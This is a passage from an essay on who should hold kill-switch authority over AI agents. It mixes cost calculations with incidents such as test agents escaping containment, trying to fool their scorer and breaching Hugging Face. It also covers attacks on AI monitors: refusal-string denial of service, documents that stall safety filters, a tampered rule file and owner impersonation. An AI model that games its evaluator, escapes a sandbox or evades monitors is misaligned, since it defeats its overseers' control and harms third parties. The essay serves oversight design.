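An executive, for example, should decide whether to accept a known fault. If engineers can't remove an error that makes 1% of refunds wrong, agents running at their normal rate will lose $432,000 a day. That might be better than leaving 835,000 customers without refunds, but perhaps not if the wrong payments all go to one criminal gang. The operator shouldn't have to make this decision, and an operator who lets the agents continue has accepted the fault without telling anyone.

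Public notice can usually wait for an executive because it takes time to establish what happened. European data protection law, for example, generally gives an organisation up to 72 hours to tell the regulator about a serious breach of personal data. But the operator should be able to send urgent warnings at once, using wording that the director approved months earlier. If the refund agents had sent customers a link to a fraudulent website, the operator could then immediately tell those customers not to click on it.

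The same reasoning applies to Claymore, although an oil platform is harder to restart than a queue of refunds. Stopping the oil would have cost Occidental some income, but the company could have resumed production once it knew more. The manager could have stopped production first and then asked Aberdeen how long to keep it shut down.

### When the executive says to keep going

An executive who can be reached quickly may still make the wrong decision. On the busiest shopping day of the year, a sales director might phone the refund operator and insist that the agents stay on. Staff often feel this pressure without being given an order. At the National Academies' workshop, Lillian Espinoza-Gala, who had served on an independent study group on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, described a BP programme called "Every Dollar Counts" that required managers to cut operating budgets by 22%. No one can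 trace a particular decision on the rig to that slogan, but staff who hear it every week can guess what their managers will think of a false trip.

Fear of losing work has the same effect. In a debate on the Piper Alpha inquiry (Hansard, 1991), one member of Parliament said that offshore contract workers expected to find "not required back" on their files if they asked questions about safety. The energy secretary replied that the government would act on evidence of victimisation and asked people to send it in. Workers who had already lost their jobs might have done so, but those still employed had good reason not to. In 1992 Parliament passed a law protecting offshore safety representatives from being dismissed or otherwise punished for their safety work.

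The international convention on safety at sea goes further and forbids a ship's owner, or anyone else, to prevent the captain from carrying out a decision the captain judges necessary for safety. The American offshore rules of 2013 also require companies to let everyone on a facility stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Neither rule covers the refund company, whose agents put money at risk rather than lives, but the director could include a similar promise in the delegation letter.

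Such promises are limited, because a tribunal may rule in favour of a dismissed operator only after the operator has spent a year without pay. It helps more if the operator can stop the payments without the executive's cooperation. The company could let the operator revoke the payment credentials from their own login and give executives no way to block it.

Executives can also have legitimate reasons to keep agents running. A hospital executive might know that a backup records system is down, so stopping the clinical agents would leave nurses without patients' allergy lists. A rule that the operator always prevails could then do harm. PagerDuty's question works well here because the executive can take command, say what harm a shutdown would cause, and have the order recorded under their own name with an expiry time. An executive who only wants to protect the day's sales figures will probably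 be much less willing to do this.

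## The argument from speed

An executive can order the agents to keep running only if somebody asks in time. The case for giving trigger authority to a monitor starts from situations in which nobody can. Its premises are that harm grows for as long as the agents keep acting, that people take time to notice a problem, choose a response and carry it out, and that in some cases the harm becomes unacceptable before they finish. Its conclusion is that the trigger must be automatic in those cases.

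The first two premises are hard to dispute, and the third is true of some systems. But the conclusion follows only if an automatic trigger would remove the delay that matters and nobody could slow the harm down instead.

### Where the time goes

The time between the first wrong action and the end of the harm has four parts. Detection lasts until a monitor or a person detects a sign of the problem. Decision lasts from that sign until a person or program chooses a response. Execution is the time the response takes to work. Confirmation is the time people need to check that the agents have stopped. If the agents haven't stopped, harm can continue unseen during this time.

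Suppose stopping the refunds takes five minutes: one for the alarm to sound, three for the refund operator to understand it and choose a mode, and one to revoke the credentials. Having the alarm revoke the credentials automatically would remove most of the last four minutes but none of the first minute. To stop the payments within two seconds, the company would also need a monitor that checks each refund as the agents make it, instead of adding up the total every minute.

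People can also save time without automating the decision if they make it in advance. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) treat the speed of an agent's actions and the arrangements for overriding it as two of six measurable dimensions of autonomy. They would give agents more autonomy only when each safety property has a measurable signal, a response chosen in advance and a clearly assigned owner for escalation.

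The time allowed for detection and intervention depends on how fast the agents can act. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, apply three hazard analysis methods to an imaginary AI company whose coding agents work on its own software. They conclude that detection and intervention together must be faster than any safety-relevant action the agents can take. A command to kill an agent may arrive too late because the warning was slow to reach the right person or because that person had to follow a slow procedure. The researchers based the company on public documents, so the study identifies ways oversight could fail but can't show how often it does.

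Those documents describe monitoring systems that take about 30 minutes to bring an agent's finished work to a reviewer. In that time, the refund agents would make 18,000 payments.

Carlucci and colleagues also offer a second way to meet their requirement when oversight is too slow, which is to slow the agents down or hold back their output until the overseers catch up. The refund company could hold every payment for ten minutes. An operator who needed five minutes could then cancel the incorrect payments before any money left, and customers would hardly notice, because card refunds often take days to arrive. The premises therefore establish that the company must either stop the agents sooner or make their actions take effect later, not that the trigger must be automatic. Delay is not an option everywhere, though. A trading program, for example, may be useless if its orders arrive ten minutes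 late.

### The cost of asking first

If every refund is wrong and there is no hold, the refund agents lose $30,000 a minute. A monitor that stops them in two seconds limits the loss to $1,000. The loss reaches $150,000 if an operator takes five minutes to stop them, and $1.35 million if an executive takes 45 minutes.

These figures show what it costs to wait when the fault is real. To decide whether a monitor should act without asking, the company must also count false trips. The rule for operators choosing a mode works here too, except that the benefit of acting is now only the harm that waiting would add. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, F the cost of a false trip, and H the harm avoided by not waiting for a person who then decides correctly. The monitor should trip without asking when

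p > F/(F + H).

For the five-minute operator, H is $150,000 minus $1,000, or $149,000. F is again $20,000 for shutdown mode and $500 for supervised mode.

| Who would decide if the monitor asked | Time to stop the payments | Harm avoided by not waiting (H) | Shut down without asking if p is above | Impose supervised mode without asking if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 5 minutes | $149,000 | 12% | 0.3% |
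| Executive | 45 minutes | $1,349,000 | 1.5% | 0.04% |

The last column assumes that supervised mode averts the same loss as shutdown mode. Careless reviewers would release up to $1,000 a minute, but allowing for this raises the operator's figure only from 0.33% to 0.35%. The size of the fault matters much more. If only a tenth of the refunds are wrong, the thresholds for the five-minute operator rise to 57% for shutdown and 3% for supervised mode.

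The monitor described earlier gives about ten false alarms for every real one, so when it sounds, there is about a 9% chance of a serious fault. Under the rule, that easily justifies automatic supervised mode, but it doesn't justify automatic shutdown if an operator can respond within five minutes. If the only person with authority were an executive 45 minutes away, the same alarm would justify automatic shutdown.

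However, this calculation compares shutdown with doing nothing while the company waits. Once the agents are in supervised mode, waiting five more minutes costs at most $5,000, so an automatic shutdown is worthwhile only if the fault is at least 80% likely. Speed is therefore a strong reason to automate the cheap switch to supervised mode, but a much weaker reason to automate the expensive shutdown that may follow. The calculation also relies on an accurate estimate of p, which is harder to get when someone deliberately causes false alarms.

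### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in a 2013 order that fined the firm $12 million.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In the days before the accident, a technician installed new software on only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which was still present on the eighth server. When orders carrying the flag reached that server, Power Peg kept sending out smaller orders because an earlier change had disconnected the counter that would have stopped it once a customer's order was complete.

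The router made more than 4 million trades while handling 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

An automatic limit could have ended this almost immediately. According to the SEC, the account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit on its total position, but Knight had not linked it to any automatic control. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in about a second. The firm relied on people to watch its positions on a system that raised no automatic alerts.

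When staff did respond, they made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which allowed the flag to activate Power Peg there too. They were trying to diagnose the fault while the router was still trading. If they had stopped the router first, they could have looked for the cause without losing more money.

But Knight had also missed a chance that didn't require a fast response. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had designed the emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them when they arrived. A one-second trip would have saved most of the money, but a person who understood the first email would have had nearly an hour and a half to prevent the entire loss before the market opened at 9:30.

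### Who can reach the kill function

Since January 2018, a European Commission regulation has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unfilled orders immediately, at every trading venue they use. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so they can cancel one program's orders without cancelling the rest.

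The regulation also requires a firm's compliance staff to have direct access to the kill function at all times or be in contact with somebody who does. This involves people other than the trader, who may hope that a losing algorithm will recover. The protection is limited because a firm can comply by making sure that compliance staff can telephone the person with access. Exchanges must have their own kill function, which they can use if, for example, a firm can't cancel its own orders and asks for help.

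The firm's kill function does not have to operate automatically, but the regulation requires automatic alerts within five seconds of a relevant event and a limit on how many times an algorithm may repeat a strategy. When an algorithm reaches that limit, the trading system must switch off until a designated staff member turns it on again.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute during its unintended trading, so regulators had good reason to take speed seriously. They still made only certain limits automatic and let people decide when to cancel everything. Their choice shows that the need for speed doesn't have to lead to a fully automatic kill switch, though it doesn't prove that this division between automatic limits and human decisions works best.

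### OpenAI, Hugging Face and the missing hours

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they used Artifactory, a shared software repository, to leave each other messages.

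Many of the agents were working on tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

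OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the alert to ExploitGym and its message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

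On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked Artifactory out of service. The next day, responders took it offline after discovering that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI had a rebuilt version running on 6 July and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the open internet through the rebuilt version.

A faster trigger would not have changed the decision on 27 June, because people had seen the alert, knew where it came from and chose to continue. A rule written beforehand might have changed it, such as one requiring a pause whenever agents under test scanned the surrounding network. In July, OpenAI did not adequately confirm that its rebuild would contain the agents. It had fixed the flaw it knew about, but the agents found another way out within two days.

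The attack on Hugging Face then moved quickly. At 4:38 a.m. UTC on 11 July, a Hugging Face server returned confidential settings to an agent. Twenty-six minutes later, working credentials were on the message board. Shortly after 4 p.m., an agent ran its first command on one of the company's servers, and in less than 13 hours the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They did this without obvious destruction, so a monitor that waited for damage would have had little to detect at first. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, described the agent as mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously.

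According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face discovered the attack through a combination of security signals, which its monitoring software sorts using a language model. The company locked the agents out on 13 July. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that responders may have lost time because the attack happened over a weekend.

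Most of the attackers had already stopped by the time Hugging Face's staff ended the rest of the attack. METR found that a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, at about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, and that all eleven of the most important coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them but doesn't know what it was. It was unlikely to have been an attempt to protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. The largest reduction in the attack therefore came from an unexplained event that no plan should count on.

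Finding out who owned the agents took much longer. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its research systems. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. Identifying the owner took seven days from the lockout and four from the public announcement.

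During that week, Hugging Face could see the harm but could only secure its own servers. OpenAI could have stopped the agents but didn't know they had caused the harm. An automatic trigger at Hugging Face could have protected its servers sooner, but it could not have stopped any of the agents.

The events of 19 July better support the argument from speed. The alert came at 12:03 p.m. UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 5:37 p.m. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, and took full control of one of the machines underneath Artifactory. An automatic trip at 12:03 would have come two hours and 40 minutes before they read the secrets. But the alert concerned unusual use of certain accounts, and responders linked it to ExploitGym only later. A monitor could have suspended those accounts immediately,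 but it may not have been able to identify which test to stop.

Confirming the shutdown took longer still. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on the model family behind most of the attack was off. OpenAI then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying behaviour. If the teams it pages can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing is therefore the default, but people still make the decision. Together, the two periods could last an hour, which is longer than the 26 minutes the agents needed on 11 July to get and share Hugging Face's credentials. OpenAI says its current monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, though it made that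 judgement with hindsight, after studying the incident. If it is right, detection would have come early enough for an hour's delay not to matter.

### Slow drift

When an agent drifts gradually, there is no obvious moment to switch it into a degraded mode. It might read a confidential file, write a summary and email it to an outside address, and only the whole sequence leaks the data. To predict such sequences, the monitor mentioned earlier from *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) looks at everything an agent has done so far instead of judging each step separately.

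The monitor tracks the most sensitive data an agent has seen, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn these into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, with 357 runs in total. They used 285 of the runs to estimate how often an agent at each level moved to each of the others in one step. Raising the table of these probabilities, P, to the fifth power gives the chance of reaching a violation within five steps. The monitor intervenes when that chance passes a set threshold.

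In research and communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, but in system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5% at every level. On the 72 runs held back for testing, the monitor caught 94.7% of the violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught only 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%.

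These results are less impressive than they look, because the monitor may owe most of its success to being given the type of task. Across all runs, agents committed violations in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the other 157. Flagging every communication and data-handling task, regardless of what the agent did, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor also has no access to the contents of emails, so some of the recorded violations may be messages from which the agent had properly removed the confidential details. The study shows that looking at sequences is promising, but it doesn't yet show that a monitor can tell a drifting agent from a careful one doing the same job.

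Drift also reduces the value of a fast trigger. Suppose the share of wrong refunds starts at 0.1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point every day, and the monitor raises an alert when the share reaches 2% on the twentieth day. By the end of that day, the company has lost about $9 million. An operator who takes five minutes to respond adds only $3,000 to the loss, which is the most that automating the response could save. Detecting the drift one day earlier would save $864,000. For this kind of fault, the company should pay for better checks before a faster switch.

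### When a fast stop does harm

A trigger that acts within two seconds may interrupt half-finished work. Carlucci and colleagues describe an operation that removes something before replacing it, so a stop between the two steps leaves the system corrupted. If a monitor kills an agent before it releases its lock on a shared file or database, other programs may be unable to continue. In trading, cancelling every order can remove a firm's protection. If a firm has bought $10 million of one share and is waiting to sell a similar one to balance the risk, the kill function cancels the sale but leaves the purchase in place.

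At the refund company, agents start ten refunds a second. If each refund takes two seconds between marking the order as settled and paying the customer, an instant halt leaves about 20 customers with orders marked as settled but no refund. The company could instead block new refunds and let those 20 finish. That would cost at most another $1,000, which may be less than finding and correcting the records by hand would cost. But if a criminal gang were receiving the money, the company might prefer to stop everything and repair the records later.

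Engineers can build both kinds of stop, but someone has to decide before the alarm sounds which one a monitor will use. The safer automatic choice is usually the one that people can more easily reverse. For the refund company, that means holding new payments, since staff can release a held payment to an honest customer a few minutes later but may never recover one sent to a thief.

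## The argument from manipulability

The main objection to giving monitors trigger authority is that anyone who can influence what a monitor observes gains part of that authority without being granted it. A monitor acts on inputs such as payment records, messages and the output of other programs. Outsiders can influence some of these, because customers write complaints and strangers can edit web pages that agents read. If a monitor holds payments within two seconds of an alarm, anyone who can set off the alarm can cause payments to be held.

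People who can manipulate the shift into a degraded mode hold part of the authority over it, and which part depends on what they can influence. A person who can cause a false trip has the authority to trigger the shift, and a person who can hide a real fault has a veto over it. Anyone who can edit the monitor's limits has authority over the threshold, and anyone who can impersonate the operator has all the operator's powers.

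### Causing a false trip

For a time, a stranger could halt some programs built on Anthropic's Claude models with a single phrase. Anthropic had published the phrase so that developers could test how their programs handled a refusal, in which the model breaks off its response for safety reasons. But the models reacted to the phrase wherever they read it, so an attacker could put it in a support ticket, a shared document or a log file, as Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*. If the program resent the saved conversation with each new request, every later request also failed until somebody removed the phrase.

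*The Refusal String Attack*, a first-person account by clawtom (2026), describes one such attack. Somebody posted the phrase on a Wikipedia talk page that an agent read on a schedule, and every run that fetched the page ended. The attacker needed only a Wikipedia account. Anthropic had disabled the phrase by May 2026, but the mistake is easy to repeat. The refund company tests its payment cut-off at the start of every shift. If the test signal also worked when it appeared in a complaint, any customer could stop the payments.

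AI monitors are open to subtler attacks. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) warned that attackers could slip text into a user's requests to make a safety filter reject them. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a way to keep the filter from answering at all. They wrote documents that led AI monitors to reason at great length about whether an agent could act. In tests on working agent software, checks took up to 148 times as long as usual. Where several agents shared a monitor, one such document delayed the other agents too. More capable monitors sometimes took even longer.

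A time limit on each check doesn't solve this problem. An attacker who makes the monitor run out of time gets past it if the agent may then go ahead, and stops the agent if it may not. The refund company could limit the damage by sending only the payment in question to a member of staff, but its 20 reviewers would fall behind if an attacker submitted more than 20 such complaints a minute.

### Hiding a real fault

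Someone who wants a fault to continue can tamper with the evidence. Perez gives the example of Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. Regulators with perfectly accurate instruments could still have got the wrong answer.

A criminal gang that knew the refund company's alarm limit could stay below it. Genuine refunds come to $30,000 a minute and the alarm sounds at $45,000, so the gang could take nearly $15,000 a minute, or $900,000 an hour, as long as each claim matched a real order. Keeping the limit secret would help only a little, because the gang could raise its claims slowly until payments stopped and then try again just below that level.

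A false trip can also hide a real fault. The security researcher Olejnik describes an automated assessment that reads a document and then runs a series of checks on it. If the document contains a phrase that stops the model, the assessment may end before the checks begin. A program that counts "no problems found" as a pass would then approve an unchecked document. The refund company should therefore treat an unfinished check as a failed one.

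Agents may resist a shutdown or distort evidence of what they have done, so a monitor should rely on records that the agents cannot alter.

### Rewriting the safety logic: Triton

In 2017, attackers reached the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant, which press reports placed in Saudi Arabia. They had been inside the company's office network for at least a year. According to the security firm FireEye, quoted in CircleID (2017), the attackers gained remote access to a workstation that engineers used for the safety system. From there they deployed Triton, malware designed to reprogram the safety system's controllers. Some controllers then went into a failed safe state, which stopped the process automatically and led the owner to investigate.

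The attackers probably didn't intend this shutdown. MITRE attributes it to a fault in the malware, and Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* explains that the controllers tripped when the code on redundant units differed. FireEye concluded with moderate confidence that the attackers were developing the ability to cause physical damage, according to *Cyber Attack Highlights Risks to Industrial Control Systems*. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute over the malware, though Perez notes that this was not a court's finding.

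An attacker gains more from controlling the safety logic than from fooling one sensor. The attackers could have shut the plant down at any time, or raised a trip point so that the controllers would not respond to a real emergency. Separating the safety system from the everyday controls did not keep them out, because engineers need a way to update the system and the attackers used the same route. The plant was lucky that the malware had a fault, but it also benefited from redundant units whose outputs could differ.

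The rules that govern an AI agent are often ordinary text, which may be easier to change than a controller's code. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts, a chat server and their own virtual machines. A researcher persuaded one agent, Ash, to help write a document of rules and keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added invented holidays on which special rules applied. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down.

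The refund company should keep the monitor's limits in an account that the agents cannot access, and require two people to approve any change. The monitor could also compare its limits every hour with a copy stored elsewhere and alert the operator if they differ. However, staff will take longer to correct a bad limit, which matters if it keeps stopping payments on a busy day.

### A stranger with the owner's name

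Ash also obeyed a researcher who had no authority over it and was pretending to be its owner. On Discord, the chat platform the agents used, the researcher changed their display name to the owner's, Chris, and asked for privileged actions. In the channel where the two had already talked, Ash noticed that the account's permanent user number was still the researcher's, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof of identity. It complied with instructions to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and settings, and reassign administrative access.

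Another researcher got Ash to withdraw from service without impersonating anyone. Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent. This researcher, one of the six, complained and dismissed every remedy as inadequate until Ash agreed to leave the server and stopped responding to other users. When the real owner told Ash to stay, it agreed immediately.

Shapira and colleagues collected individual cases, so their study cannot show how often such attacks would succeed. But both attacks depended on the agent inferring from a conversation who was entitled to stop it. The refund company can avoid that weakness by keeping the stop control outside the model and behind a login. A customer could then not halt the agent by claiming to be the duty operator.

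### How far to trust an alarm

Even without an attacker, alarms become less trustworthy as faults become rarer. Suppose a serious fault affects the refund agents in one hour out of 10,000, or about once in 14 months of continuous operation. The monitor catches 95% of these faults and gives a false alarm in 0.5% of normal hours. Over 10,000 hours, it produces on average 0.95 real alarms and about 50 false ones, so the chance that a given alarm is real is 0.95/50.95, or about 1.9%.

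If an operator could stop the agents in five minutes, acting without asking breaks even when the alarm is right 12% of the time for shutdown mode and 0.3% of the time for supervised mode. An alarm that is right 1.9% of the time therefore justifies automatic supervised mode but not automatic shutdown. If the fault would affect only a tenth of refunds, the threshold for supervised mode rises to about 3%, and the alarm no longer justifies that mode either.

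The company could add a second monitor and act only when both raise the alarm. If their errors are independent, both will catch a real fault about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), and both will give a false alarm in 0.0025% of hours (0.005 × 0.005), or about 0.25 times in 10,000 hours. An alarm from both is real about 78% of the time, which is well above the 12% needed for shutdown but just short of the 80% needed if the agents are already in supervised mode. But the pair misses nearly 10% of real faults, compared with 5% for one monitor.

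Shared errors quickly lower the 78%. If 10% of each monitor's false alarms come from something that sets off both, such as a rush of claims after a holiday sale, the two will raise a false alarm together about five times in 10,000 hours. Only 15% of their joint alarms will then be real.

| What sounds the alarm | Real alarms in 10,000 hours | False alarms in 10,000 hours | Chance that an alarm is real |
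|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 0.95 | 50 | 1.9% |
| Two independent monitors that agree | 0.90 | 0.25 | 78% |
| Two monitors that agree, with 10% of false alarms shared | 0.90 | 5.2 | 15% |
| Two monitors with identical errors | 0.95 | 50 | 1.9% |

An attacker can deliberately cause different models to make the same errors. The text that Zhou and colleagues developed against one freely available model also worked on eight others, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Two AI monitors from different companies may therefore be less independent than they appear.

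Attackers can also cause far more false alarms than the monitor would produce by itself. Ten induced false trips a day would cost the company $200,000 a day if each shut the agents down, but only $5,000 if each imposed supervised mode. This is a good reason to make supervised mode the automatic response, but the company still couldn't tolerate the attack indefinitely. The expected savings from having the monitor act sooner than an operator who takes five minutes are about $142,000 over 10,000 hours, and the induced trips would cost that much in four weeks even in supervised mode.

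### The circuit breaker of January 2016

An automatic trip can make things worse even when nobody is trying to abuse it, if the people it affects can anticipate it. After a stock-market crash in 2015, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5% from the previous day's close. A 7% move stopped trading for the rest of the day.

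The circuit breaker lasted four trading days. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, describes the first and last of them. On 4 January, a 5% fall in the index halted trading at 1:12 p.m. for 15 minutes. After trading resumed, the fall reached 7% at 1:33 and the market closed. On 7 January, the index was down 5% at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the market opened, and down 7% by 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker from the following day.

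Many people blamed a "magnet effect", in which a circuit breaker draws prices towards its limit. An investor who expects a halt may sell at once to avoid being stuck with the shares while news comes in (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). Those sales push prices closer to the limit and give others a reason to sell. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which this happens. It also reports that in American stock futures from 2013 to 2020, prices became more volatile and trading heavier as the market neared its limit.

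The evidence from China is mixed. Jian and colleagues studied second-by-second prices of stock index futures. As the index fell towards the limit, a further price fall did not become more likely and ordinary volatility did not rise. But sudden price jumps, especially downward ones, became more likely. This pattern was absent in a comparison period without a circuit breaker, when the index also moved far enough to have triggered one. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found a similar pull towards the daily limits on individual stocks when a market-wide halt was near, although it relied on a small group of stocks.

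Other evidence casts doubt on whether the circuit breaker caused the slump. Fortune (2016) reported that the Chinese regulator's spokesman, Deng Ge, said it was "not the main reason" but accepted that its harm had outweighed its benefit. The index had been down at least 5% during 25 separate periods in 2015, when there was no circuit breaker. Two days of halts are too few to separate the rule's effect from that of investors' other worries. The rule probably sped up the last part of each fall, but it may not have started either one.

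China's limits were also badly placed. American limits are 7%, 13% and 20%, and Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) notes that after 3:25 p.m. only a 20% fall stops trading. China's limits were lower and only two percentage points apart, although its market was more volatile. According to Vereckey, Chen recommends wider limits for volatile markets and advises regulators to look for direct evidence that trading has broken down instead of relying on prices alone.

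The refund company's monitor could cause a similar cycle. After 15 minutes in supervised mode, about 8,700 customers are waiting for refunds worth about $435,000. If the company adds agents to clear the queue, payments may pass $45,000 a minute and set off the alarm again. The limit allows 900 refunds a minute and new claims account for 600, which leaves 300 a minute for the queue. At that rate, clearing it would take about half an hour. Customers who hear that refunds keep stopping may also hurry to claim, much as investors hurried to sell.

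### What protection costs

Authentication, which means checking who sent a command, is the obvious defence against impersonation. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user number in the agent's instructions. However, a number from one chat service cannot verify a command sent by email or telephone, so they consider cryptographic proof or several separate checks safer. A familiar voice is weak evidence of identity, since *Security of Internet of Agents* (2025) warns that attackers can use AI-generated content to pass as a system's human owner.

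Authentication also shuts out people who should be able to stop the system, such as an operator who has lost a security key. The company can reduce this problem by asking for stronger proof only where a false command would do more harm. Any employee's badge might be enough for supervised mode, while shutdown would require an operator's login and a security key.

Independent signals make it harder to deceive a monitor. Customers write the complaints but don't control the company's record of its bank balance, so a forged complaint alone cannot set off both a monitor that reads complaints and one that watches the balance. If the company requires both before a shutdown, as in a plant's two-out-of-two voting, false shutdowns become much harder to cause. But an attacker who can silence either monitor can then block the shutdown. The company can limit the harm by letting either monitor impose supervised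 mode and requiring both only for an automatic shutdown.

Graded responses reduce what an attacker gains from a false trip. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has filters that send certain flagged requests to a weaker model instead of cutting the user off. At first, Anthropic made this switch silently for some requests about developing advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reported that, after criticism, the company said it would make every such switch visible. Visible switches let honest users object to mistakes, but they also help an attacker learn which requests set off the filter. A milder response also lets some harm through, since careless reviewers in supervised mode will still approve wrong refunds.

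If the monitor loses its authority after three false trips in a day, a gang could cause three and then begin the real fraud. It would be better for the monitor to keep its authority and for the third trip to alert an operator, who would look for the source. Frichette similarly recommends sending an alert when refusals become frequent and isolating the sessions that cause them. If all the false trips come from complaints about one product, the company can send those complaints to staff and let the agents handle the rest, though honest customers who bought that product will then wait longer.

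### From a command to a message

Railways found another remedy by changing what the alarm does. A British law of 1868 required trains to have a way for passengers to communicate with the crew. By 1933, the handle in the carriage carried the words "to stop train", with a £5 penalty for improper use. Today, between stations, the alarm once again only sends a message to the driver, so a malicious passenger can distract the driver but can no longer strand a train in a tunnel.

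This change has a drawback when the danger is real. In 2013 an electrical fault filled a carriage with smoke at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen people, some of them children, climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track. At Clapham Common in 2023, around 100 passengers got themselves off a train that was partly in a tunnel. Perez points out that in both cases the alarm worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers that the crew had received it.

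A message therefore needs an acknowledgement, and a rule for what happens if no decision follows. The Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898 included such a rule for the small explosive charges that crews clipped to the track to warn approaching trains. A driver who ran over a charge had to stop and, if no further signal followed, treat the silence as a danger signal.

The refund company could handle warnings from outsiders in a similar way. If a bank reported suspicious refunds, the company's system would acknowledge the report and alert the operator, then switch to supervised mode if the operator did nothing for two minutes. That delay could cost $60,000 if the report were true. If an impostor sent a false report while the operator was away from the desk, the company would lose $500.

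### Deceiving people instead

Operators and executives can be deceived too, so the risk of manipulation alone isn't a reason to prefer them to monitors. A caller who sounds like the director might persuade an operator to stop the refunds, or to leave them running during a fraud. At La Porte, staff misread accurate alarms even though nobody was trying to mislead them. An operator who relies on the monitor's screen will believe whatever an attacker makes it display. Asking the operator to approve a trip adds protection only if the operator can check something else, such as by looking at the bank balance or phoning a few customers.

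People and monitors do fail in different ways. A monitor is likely to repeat its mistake, at high speed, whenever it receives the same input, and attackers may be able to practise on a similar model first. An operator who has already taken two strange calls will probably be suspicious of the third. But operators also get tired, worry about what their managers will think and sometimes take bribes, and they can't read 600 complaints a minute.

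The weakness is that one unverified message can trigger an expensive action, no matter who receives it. Under the refund company's plan, the operator can shut the agents down alone, so a convincing phone call could cost the company $20,000. The operator could instead impose supervised mode immediately and call back on a number the company has on file. If the callback takes two minutes and the emergency is real, careless reviewers would release at most $2,000 in the meantime.

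## Who may restart, bypass or overrule

After the operator calls back and learns whether the emergency was real, somebody has to decide when the refund agents may pay customers again. A sensible starting principle is that moving a system into a more restricted mode should require less authority than moving it back. The refund company's plan mostly follows this principle. A monitor can impose supervised mode by itself, but the agents can leave read-only access only when the operator and a finance manager agree.

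### Why restoring should be harder

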